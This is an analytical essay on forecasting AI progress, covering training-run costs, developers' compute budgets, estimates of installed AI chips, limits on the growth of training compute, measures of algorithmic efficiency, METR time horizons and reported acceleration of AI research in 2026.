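Estimated costs for 2026 are lower. Most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Kaplan's disclosure, so their final runs would have cost less than $140 million each on the same assumptions. Vladimir Nesov's guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0 would put its cost at about $420 million. A $1 billion run would need about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok 4 took, and no public estimate clearly puts a 2026 model at that level. A secret run might have exceeded it, and computing prices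 have risen, which would raise all of these costs. But the forecast's deadline is only weeks away, and the evidence so far suggests that the trend held until mid-2025 and that some leading developers then stopped following it.

### The final run and the company's whole bill

Lack of money does not explain the absence of a billion-dollar training run. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. Final training runs are a small part of such budgets.

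The clearest breakdown of compute spending is OpenAI's for 2024, which Epoch AI pieced together from press reports of documents shown to investors. Those documents included projections for the last quarter. OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training compute, $2 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on answering users' requests. The final training runs for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and the other models of that period cost about $450 million in total, using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, or 9 percent of the $5 billion for training and research. Even with every estimate at the top of its range, the share would be only about 30 percent. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and models that OpenAI had not released.

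Final training runs account for a much smaller share of OpenAI's research and training spending than earlier work on single models would suggest. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. For GPT-4, they put the hardware cost of the whole development at $90 million. OpenAI's research and training bill in 2024 was about 11 times the cost of its final runs, partly because a company works on many projects at once and some of them lead to models in later years. A fixed ratio is therefore a bad way to forecast a company's budget from the cost of a final run, or the cost of a run from the budget.

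At You's rates of 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, company spending has also grown faster than the cost of frontier runs did up to 2023. The Anthropic series rises from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, which implies growth of about 4.2x a year. Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* reports that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on infrastructure in 2025, which implies a similar rate of 4.1x a year from 2023 to 2025.

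Anthropic's total compute bill grew 3.8x between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The cost of serving paying customers grew 2.3x, while spending on training, research and internal use grew 4.9x by Tom's Hardware's estimate. The 4.9x rate is a better basis than the overall rate for forecasting the compute available for new models, at least while it lasts. But it includes the cost of running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, so it doesn't measure training alone.

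For OpenAI, the growth rate depends on what counts as compute spending. Epoch AI's introduction to its data on AI companies reported that OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill would exceed $15 billion, around three times the 2024 figure. But training, research and serving users added up to $6.8 billion in 2024, which makes the increase only 2.2x. The 3x figure implies a 2024 bill of about $5 billion, which would fit if it left out research compute. OpenAI then committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's overview of who uses AI chips. That would be up to 3.3 times the 2025 bill.

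How much compute a company's spending buys depends on the price of compute, which has recently risen instead of falling. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic ran short of capacity and bought $5 billion worth at short notice, paying well above its long-term contract prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Market rates for short-term rental had risen more than 40 percent from their low in February 2026, according to Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*. If a company's spending grows 4x in a year and operations per dollar improve by the usual 1.4x, its compute grows 5.6x. If the price of the same computation rises 40 percent instead, its compute grows only 2.9x. Long-term contracts protect developers from part of such a rise, so Anthropic's growth in compute probably lies between these two figures.

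OpenAI does not plan to keep tripling its spending. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that the company expects to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. If spending started at $50 billion in 2026 and tripled every year, the five-year total would be about $6 trillion. A total of $856 billion corresponds to growth of only about 1.65x a year. OpenAI's plans have changed before, but a forecaster who extends the 3x rate to 2030 is assuming that the company will spend about seven times what it has told investors it will spend.

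## What changes when installed chips are counted instead of training runs?

Counting installed chips gives forecasters a total for the whole industry, even if they don't know how much compute went into any particular model. This helps because many leading developers now keep their training compute secret, while chip makers still report revenue. But the measured growth in installed chips also depends on the time window, which chip makers are included and the unit of measurement.

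### From chip sales to a stock

Nvidia does not publish regular sales figures for each type of chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group estimates them by splitting Nvidia's quarterly revenue among chip types, then dividing each type's revenue by its estimated price. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated these totals at 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

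To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, a chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an H100. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The stock is then

stock now = stock a year ago × share still in use + chips sold since

Epoch AI assumes that no chips are retired, which causes fairly little error when sales grow fast. If sales grow 2.5x a year, chips more than four years old provide only 2.6 percent of all the computing power ever sold. If sales grew 1.4x a year, they would provide 26 percent, so retirements would matter much more after a slowdown.

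### Why the stock lags behind sales

When chip sales have grown at a constant rate for many years, the stock of installed chips grows at that rate too. If sales growth then changes, the stock's growth rate takes years to match it, because the stock still includes chips sold before the change.

Suppose chip sales have long doubled every year and then begin to quadruple every year. If no chips retire and sales are running at 1 unit a year when the growth rate changes, the installed stock at that moment is 1 / ln 2, or about 1.44 units.

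| Years after the change | Annual rate of sales | Added during the year | Stock | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1.44 | 2.0x |
| 1 | 4 | 2.16 | 3.61 | 2.5x |
| 2 | 16 | 8.66 | 12.3 | 3.4x |
| 3 | 64 | 34.6 | 46.9 | 3.8x |

A forecaster who measured the stock over the first two years would find growth of 2.9x a year, although sales were quadrupling each year. The stock also lags when sales growth slows. If sales went from quadrupling to doubling each year, the stock would grow 3.0x, 2.3x and 2.1x in the next three years.

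Growth in AI chip sales has slowed in much the same way. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy H100s, and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. The next table totals Epoch's sales estimates by year, with the 2025 figures more heavily rounded.

| Year | Stock at year end (million H100-equivalents) | Growth of the stock | Sales compared with the year before |
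|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | – | – |
| 2023 | 1.6 | 5.6x | 4.6x |
| 2024 | 6.9 | 4.4x | 4.1x |
| 2025 | about 20 | about 3x | 2.7x |

From mid-2025 to mid-2026, the stock grew 2.6x, close to the growth rate of sales. Extending 2024's 4.4x growth for one more year would have given a forecast of 30 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 50% more than the estimated stock.

The 5.6x growth figure for 2023 is probably too high, because the data leave out chips sold before 2022. If those chips had as much total computing power as the ones sold during 2022, the stock grew only 3.3x in 2023. Including them would lower growth for the year to September 2025 only slightly, from 3.3x to 3.2x.

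### What each estimate covers

Published growth rates for AI hardware refer to quite different things:

| Quantity | Period | Growth a year | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of all Nvidia chips | since 2019 | 2.3x | one designer |
| Computing power sold each quarter | since 2022 | 3.3x | all major designers, some only from 2024 |
| Computing power sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5x | all major designers |
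| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5x | dataset with 10–20 percent of capacity |
| Largest single data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3x | one site at a time |
| All computing in the US | several decades | about 1.4x | computers of every kind |

The supercomputer figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) and describes the biggest systems, which could grow faster or slower than the total. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months for the systems in that paper. The newer series starts with the boom already under way and includes only record-holders, so it is not clear that growth in large systems has sped up.

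The figure for US computing comes from Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. They multiplied investment in computers by the operations per second that a dollar bought, and subtracted depreciation using official statistics. The resulting stock of computing power roughly doubles every two years. To estimate how much of it AI uses, they assumed a constant fraction, but they acknowledge that this fraction has probably risen. Nvidia's revenue equaled 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022. Growth in a stock that includes every office computer would therefore badly underestimate growth in AI compute.

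The most widely applicable figure is 3.3x, which covers all major chip designers and has an interval from 2.7x to 4.1x. Epoch AI presents it as growth in total computing capacity, but estimated it from quarterly sales. Sales and total capacity grow at the same rate only after a long period of steady growth, and there has been no such period since 2022.

The fitted growth rate also depends on whether the last quarter is included. A line fitted to Epoch AI's published sales from the first quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025 gives growth of 3.9x a year. Adding the fourth quarter of 2025, for which the table has only partial sales, lowers the rate to 3.4x. The partial quarter may explain why the published rate is only 3.3x, although Epoch AI could also have used an earlier version of the data. Over five years, growth of 3.9x a year produces more than twice as much compute as growth of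 3.3x.

### Makers that enter the data late

Epoch AI's sales data begin in early 2022 for Nvidia and late 2022 for Google, but only in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Total sales appear to jump when those three are added because their earlier sales are missing. Epoch AI considers the effect on the growth rate minimal because the three companies had less than 10 percent of production in early 2024, but in its table they account for 25 percent of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year.

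If the three makers whose sales before 2024 are missing from the data are left out, sales in 2024 were 3.1 times those of 2023 instead of 4.1 times, and the fitted growth rate for 2022 to late 2025 falls from 3.9x to 3.5x a year. The three makers did sell chips before 2024, so 3.9x is too high for the industry, but how much too high is unknown without the missing sales figures.

A shorter window is often noisier, but here it removes the bias from makers that enter the data late, because every maker is in the data at both ends. From September 2024 to September 2025, the stock grew 3.3x with or without the late entrants. Epoch AI's study of who owns AI chips also started in 2024, because totals based on less than a year of past sales were unstable.

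Errors in the estimated mix of chips can also distort growth measured over a short window. If Nvidia's figure of 3 million Blackwell chips is right and Epoch AI's is too low, the stock grew about 3.6x in that year instead of 3.3x. Nearly all Blackwell chips were new, so the undercount would affect only the total at the end of the window.

### Chips, operations and inference capacity

The number of chips grows much more slowly than their total computing power. In Epoch AI's data, makers sold 1.2 times as many chips in the third quarter of 2025 as a year before, but those chips had 2.9 times the computing power. By the same comparison, the stock of chips grew 2.1x and its computing power 3.3x. Pilz and colleagues found that more chips and better chips each raised the computing power of leading supercomputers by 1.6x a year. The cost of these systems grew 1.9x a year and their power demand 2.0x.

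News reports often confuse chips with H100-equivalents. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote that the world had about 20 million AI chips, and that the number would double every nine months and reach 200 million by the end of 2028. At that pace, tenfold growth takes 30 months, so the forecast must start in mid-2026. But 20 million is Epoch AI's estimate in H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. By mid-2026, the stock was about 33 million H100-equivalents, which would grow to about 330 million by the end of 2028 at the same pace.

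A forecast of the actual number of chips depends on whether it extends the growth in total chips sold or in quarterly sales. Makers had sold about 19 million chips by September 2025. If that total kept growing 2.1x a year, it would reach about 220 million at the end of 2028. If quarterly sales kept growing 1.2x a year, the total would be less than 70 million. Both rates come from the same table and the same twelve months. The lower forecast is more consistent, because the total cannot keep growing 2.1x a year when sales grow only 1.2x.

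Even chip shipments can give a misleading picture of growth over a single quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, and that their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Compared with Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2025, the number of chips shipped had barely changed, but their total computing power was 2.5 times higher.

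H100-equivalents are based on peak operations per second, but a chip that serves users also needs fast access to a large memory. Epoch AI therefore developed a second unit, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents. In the test case, each request has a context of 262,000 tokens already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on operations per second, memory size, memory speed, connections between chips and support for low-precision numbers.

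Measured by inference capacity, the stock of installed AI chips grew 4.6x between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.6x in 8-bit operations. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90 percent interval of 4.2x to 5.1x for the growth in inference capacity. Blackwell chips explain most of the difference between the two measures, because they made up half of the stock in 8-bit operations but 73 percent in inference capacity. One chip from the GB300, the latest Blackwell system, has eight times the inference capacity of an H200, which is an improved version of the H100.

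Inference capacity is the better basis for estimating how many AI agents the world could run, while 8-bit operations are closer to what limits training. But inference capacity's growth of 4.6x a year is a poor rate to extend. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, so growth of the stock should fall towards 3.3x. Each chip in Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has only about 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300. The index is also theoretical. When Epoch AI tested it with the language model Kimi K3, GB300 chips delivered about half the predicted output.

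### How far training compute can outgrow the stock

No training run can use more chips than exist, which makes the stock a useful check on forecasts of training compute:

training compute = world stock × developer's share × portion used for the run × length of run × utilisation

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, while the total computing power of installed chips now grows about 2.5x a year. If both rates continue, the other factors that determine training compute must together double every year. Better utilisation can contribute little, so most of the increase has to come from longer runs, leading developers holding a larger share of the world's chips, or developers using a larger share of their own chips for a single run.

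Longer runs have an economic limit. A developer that trains for longer performs more operations, but commits earlier to chips and methods that soon become outdated. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date, lasts L years and uses the chips and methods available when it starts. If these improve by a combined factor G a year, the useful compute is proportional to L × G^(−L), which is highest at

L = 1 / ln G

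Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year and that algorithms improve 3x. Multiplying these rates gives a G of 4.05 and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms improved 6x a year instead of 3x, the formula would give less than six months.

Since 2020, the training time of the largest language models has grown 1.4x a year. At that rate it would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers could compensate by using more chips, including chips spread across several sites, but they would then reach the other limits sooner.

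The share of the world's chips that leading developers use is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The range depends largely on how long chips take to install. Epoch AI's later estimates for the three companies add up to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or 18 percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The share rises to 22 percent if chips take three months to install, because about 16 million would have been running, and to 30 percent if they take six months, because about 12 million would have been.

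OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The table shows when the three companies would use all the world's AI compute if their own compute kept quadrupling every year from the end of 2025.

| Share at the end of 2025 | World stock grows 3x a year | World stock grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | August 2031 | June 2029 |
| 30 percent | March 2030 | July 2028 |

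The 3x rate is how fast the stock grew in 2025, and the 2.5x rate is how fast quarterly sales have grown since 2024. Choosing between them moves the date by about two years, at least as much as the uncertainty about the companies' share does. Growth would slow before these dates because Google, Meta and many smaller users also need chips. Leading developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, already used about 38 percent of operational compute at the end of 2025, assuming a three-month lag.

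A developer can also devote a larger share of its chips to one run. Epoch AI's range for the number of chips used to train GPT-4.5 has a midpoint of 63,000 H100s. That is about 1.3 percent of the world's stock in September 2024, but 16 percent of the 386,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of that year. Using all of OpenAI's chips would have given the run about six times as many, but OpenAI would have had to stop all research and all service to customers. Using half would have given it about three times as many. Once a developer's own compute grows only 2.5x a year, a threefold increase in the share used for one run can keep training compute growing 5x a year for another 1.6 years.

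If a developer uses a constant portion of its computing power for each training run, its training compute can grow only through more computing power or longer runs. When its computing power grows 4x a year and its runs get 1.4x longer each year, the highest sustainable growth in training compute is 5.6x a year. The maximum falls to 4x once runs stop getting longer, and to 2.5x, the growth rate of world compute, once the developer's share of world compute also stops rising.

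These steps lower a five-year forecast of training compute about ninefold. At 5x a year, training compute grows 3,125-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2031. If growth is instead 5x a year until mid-2027, 4x until mid-2029 and 2.5x after that, training compute grows about 350-fold. The dates are uncertain, but anyone who forecasts 5x throughout has to explain where the additional chips will come from.

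### Do longer construction times slow growth?

The stock itself may also grow more slowly as projects get larger. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that investors will not risk hundreds of billions of dollars at once. They will fund one expansion, wait for the resulting models to earn money and then decide on the next. Each round takes longer than the last, because larger projects need things that take longer to build:

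| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

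From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. The size of this delay depends on how lead times add up over successive rounds of investment. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would move the date only to about 2032. Epoch AI also thought the effect could plausibly be half as large as it had assumed.

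Growth at the leading companies has since been faster than this argument implied. OpenAI, for example, plans to spend roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. The argument's estimate for very large sites was reasonable, since gigawatt data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. But companies build many of them at the same time, and investors have funded new ones before earlier ones paid off.

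Anthropic's expansion is the best-documented example. When the company announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion in debt linked to the plan. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and about $15.2 billion for data centres at five sites before those sites could earn any rent.

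The lenders relied on Broadcom and Google as well as Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt up to a limit, and Google supports the data-centre leases. Most of the protected TPU debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection pays 8.5 percent. Lenders still release the TPU money in about 16 stages, but these depend on equipment deliveries rather than on profits from the previous generation of models. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

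There is also some evidence for a slowdown. Chip rental prices rose during 2026, which suggests that supply was not keeping up with demand. Epoch AI also found hints that growth in quarterly chip sales has fallen further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Rubin chips show up in the sales figures. OpenAI's plans imply slightly slower growth. If its target for 2027 means 12 gigawatts of data centres, meeting it would require power capacity to grow 2.5x a year from the end of 2025, compared with 3x before.

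Forecasters also can't learn much from the Anthropic deals about the largest projects in the argument, those that need new chip factories. AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Once leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can keep growing 4x a year only if the total compute sold each year does too. With compute per dollar improving 1.4x a year, spending would have to grow almost 2.9x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2029, about a quarter of the current US economy.

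If such growth ended, the stock of chips would slow only gradually. If the computing power sold had been growing 2.5x a year and spending then stopped rising, better chips would still make it grow 1.4x a year. The stock would grow 2.1x in the first year and 1.7x in the second.

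## Do measures of algorithmic progress and capability have the same problem?

Researchers can count operations, dollars and chips, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency and capability from how well models do on tests. They therefore have to choose a measure before they choose a time window, a sample or a curve, and the choice of measure can change the estimated growth rate more than the other choices do.

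### How the performance level sets the rate

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given performance, so its growth rate depends on the performance chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, demonstrated this with models that label photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. For five levels of accuracy, they estimated how quickly the required compute halved:

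| Images labelled correctly | Halving time | Efficiency gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 7.7 months | 2.9x |
| 70 percent | 7.5 months | 3.0x |
| 80 percent | 6.7 months | 3.5x |
| 84 percent | 5.4 months | 4.7x |
| 88 percent | 0.67 months | about 250,000x |

The extreme result in the last row follows from the definition. With old methods, accuracy rises more slowly as compute increases. Those methods could still have reached an easy target with more compute, so newer methods save only a moderate amount. For a target near the old methods' ceiling, they would have needed an almost unlimited amount, and newer methods save nearly all of it. The 88 percent row probably also covers few models and a short period, because top models of the time reached only about 87 percent without extra training data.

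In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as the target and found that the compute needed to reach it halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a single target by fitting one equation to the accuracy of all their models. They estimated a halving time of nine months, or 2.5x a year, with a 95 percent interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months. Over five years, the ends of that interval give efficiency gains of about 120,000-fold and 5-fold.

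### Sixfold or sixtyfold a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then separated the effect of compute from that of better algorithms:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, each trained with a single recipe. Their estimates of k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

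The estimate is very uncertain because k is in the exponent. Using only Llama 2 gives 4x a year, using only Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. The estimate also depends on the sample, and its central value rose to 9x when Ho and colleagues selected the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable models.

They also left out distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger model. Suppose a distilled model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train and matches an older model that took 2 × 10²⁵. Efficiency has improved 20-fold if we count only the distilled model's own training run. But if the larger model took 10²⁶ FLOP, the two together used more compute than the older model.

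In December 2025, Aaron Scher argued on LessWrong that the rate might be about 60x a year. For each of several capability levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any model before them. A weighted average of the slopes gave 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60x, while the median slope gave 16x.

The two analyses define progress differently. Scher's measures catch-up progress, which is how much less compute a later developer needs to reproduce an existing ability. That developer can learn from published methods and the outputs of stronger models. The sixfold figure measures how much more capability leading developers get from a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is more useful for predicting when a small company will match today's best model, but a forecaster who multiplies 60x by the growth in frontier compute assumes that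 leading developers can learn in the same way.

Part of the gap could still come from the time window and the value of k. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose 0.55 units a year overall, but 0.69 units a year after April 2024. In their equation, the annual growth factors for compute and efficiency multiply to e^(slope/k), where the slope is the annual rise in capability. If compute grows 5x a year, the overall slope and the average k imply that efficiency also grows about 5x a year. Using the recent slope raises this estimate to 12x, and also using Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 raises it to roughly 60x.

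Any error in the compute data also causes an error in the equation's estimate of algorithmic progress. With the overall slope and average k, annual compute growth and annual efficiency growth multiply to 26x. If frontier compute has grown only 2x a year instead of 5x, efficiency must have grown 13x a year. Overestimating compute growth, as outsiders may have done for Anthropic, therefore means underestimating algorithmic progress by the same factor.

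### Time horizons since 2019, 2023 and 2025

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of task that each model has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them, then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed. METR thinks these times are probably too long, because people with no background on a project work slowly, but a constant error would not affect the growth rate.

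In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with a larger set of tasks. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* gives newer figures from METR's results file, which runs to April 2026.

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | original | 196 days | 3.6x |
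| 2019 to 2025 | revised | 197 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 to 2025 | original | 165 days | 4.6x |
| 2023 to 2025 | revised | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 to 2025 | revised | about 4 months | 8x |
| 2025 only | revised | about 3 months | 16x |
| 2019 to April 2026 | revised | 188 days | 3.8x |
| 2023 to April 2026 | revised | 129 days | 7.1x |

Changing the tasks made the trend since 2023 about a quarter faster, measured in doublings per year. It did not change the long trend, so a forecaster who used the long window would not have noticed the revision.

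METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours. If the horizon doubled every 188 days for three more years, it would reach about four months of full-time work. Doubling every 129 days would bring it to a little over two years of work, and doubling every three months would bring it to about 25 years.

The most recent models have the most influence on the trend and the least reliable measurements. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of about 40 minutes. An increase from 40 minutes to the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6, over 14 months, implies a doubling time of 3.4 months. The doubling time would be 4.8 months at the low end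 of the interval and 2.1 months at the high end, so annual growth could be anywhere from under 6x to over 50x because of the uncertainty about this one model. Lee concludes that the recent acceleration could be a statistical artifact.

METR has since warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The last model added in its May 2026 update was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and the page still listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as unmeasured. The series therefore offers little evidence about growth in the second half of 2026.

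Unlike compute, capability is also measured in units that are a matter of convention. Suppose time horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours come a year apart. Progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, but in hours the yearly gain rises fourfold, from 3 to 12. The logarithmic scale is a natural choice because METR's data lie close to a straight line on it, but that doesn't prove each doubling is an equally large step in ability. The benchmark index of Ho and colleagues has the same weakness, since its intervals depend on the equation they used to combine the scores.

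### Did capabilities speed up in 2024?

On that index, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38 percent of the time on average. Epoch AI found a 90 percent acceleration in its own index, also in April 2024, but that index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, so the two findings are nearly the same result. Epoch AI also found a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

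Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts their units into time horizons. Over three years, the time horizon would grow about 50-fold at the rate before the break and about 2,000-fold at the rate after it. For their own forecast, they used the average rate over the whole period, which gives about 440-fold growth.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough test so far. It covers four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a new index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. For each one, Epoch AI compared eight curves, where y is the score and t the number of years since the first observation:

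| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | one pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet at a break | changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises |
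| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

Because the time horizons are already logarithms, the exponential curve means for them that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One contained every model that set a record, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave each day a value, either by carrying the latest record forward or by drawing a line from one record to the next. This interpolation keeps a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

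To imitate real forecasting, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data only, predicted the later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It also checked whether dropping a single model, or a tenth of the days, made a different curve rank first.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, whichever way Epoch AI prepared the data. Across these three, the best description was one that separated reasoning models, such as o1, from the others. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fit well, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

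Results on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted them best. This may be because models get only five attempts at each problem and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could also have gone unnoticed.

Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

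The expanding windows are also less independent than they look. The first fits ended between January 2024 and January 2025, so nearly all the forecasts concern one event, the arrival of reasoning models. The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known to draw this distinction. The test gives good evidence that progress sped up once, but much less evidence about whether the pace will keep rising, as it would on a hyperbolic curve but not on a second straight line.

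### METR's analyses of OpenAI and Anthropic

Two analyses from November 2026 point to another acceleration, this time using companies' internal data. One concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's newest models are below 0.8. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with more compute, would have suggested a slowdown.

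The factor of seven depends heavily on the comparison period. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI was getting most of its gains from later stages of training. If GPT-5.2 was still near 0.91, the loss fell about 0.02 a year between early 2022 and the end of 2025, and the 2026 rate, seven times as fast, was about 0.15 a year. The loss fell about 0.08 in the single year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so pretraining progress in 2026 was about twice as fast as in that year.

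Some of the curve's shape may also come from how OpenAI measured it. The company changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and thezvi worries that the curve may not correct for this. The test dataset is also small. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI accepts that progress sped up in 2026 but attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI automating its research.

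The other analysis is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which followed an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main estimate, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

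METR gave a wider interval, about 1.3 to 3, for its broader conclusion that capabilities are advancing twice as fast. Its productivity figures are even less reliable because they come from interviews and informal polls, in which staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI.

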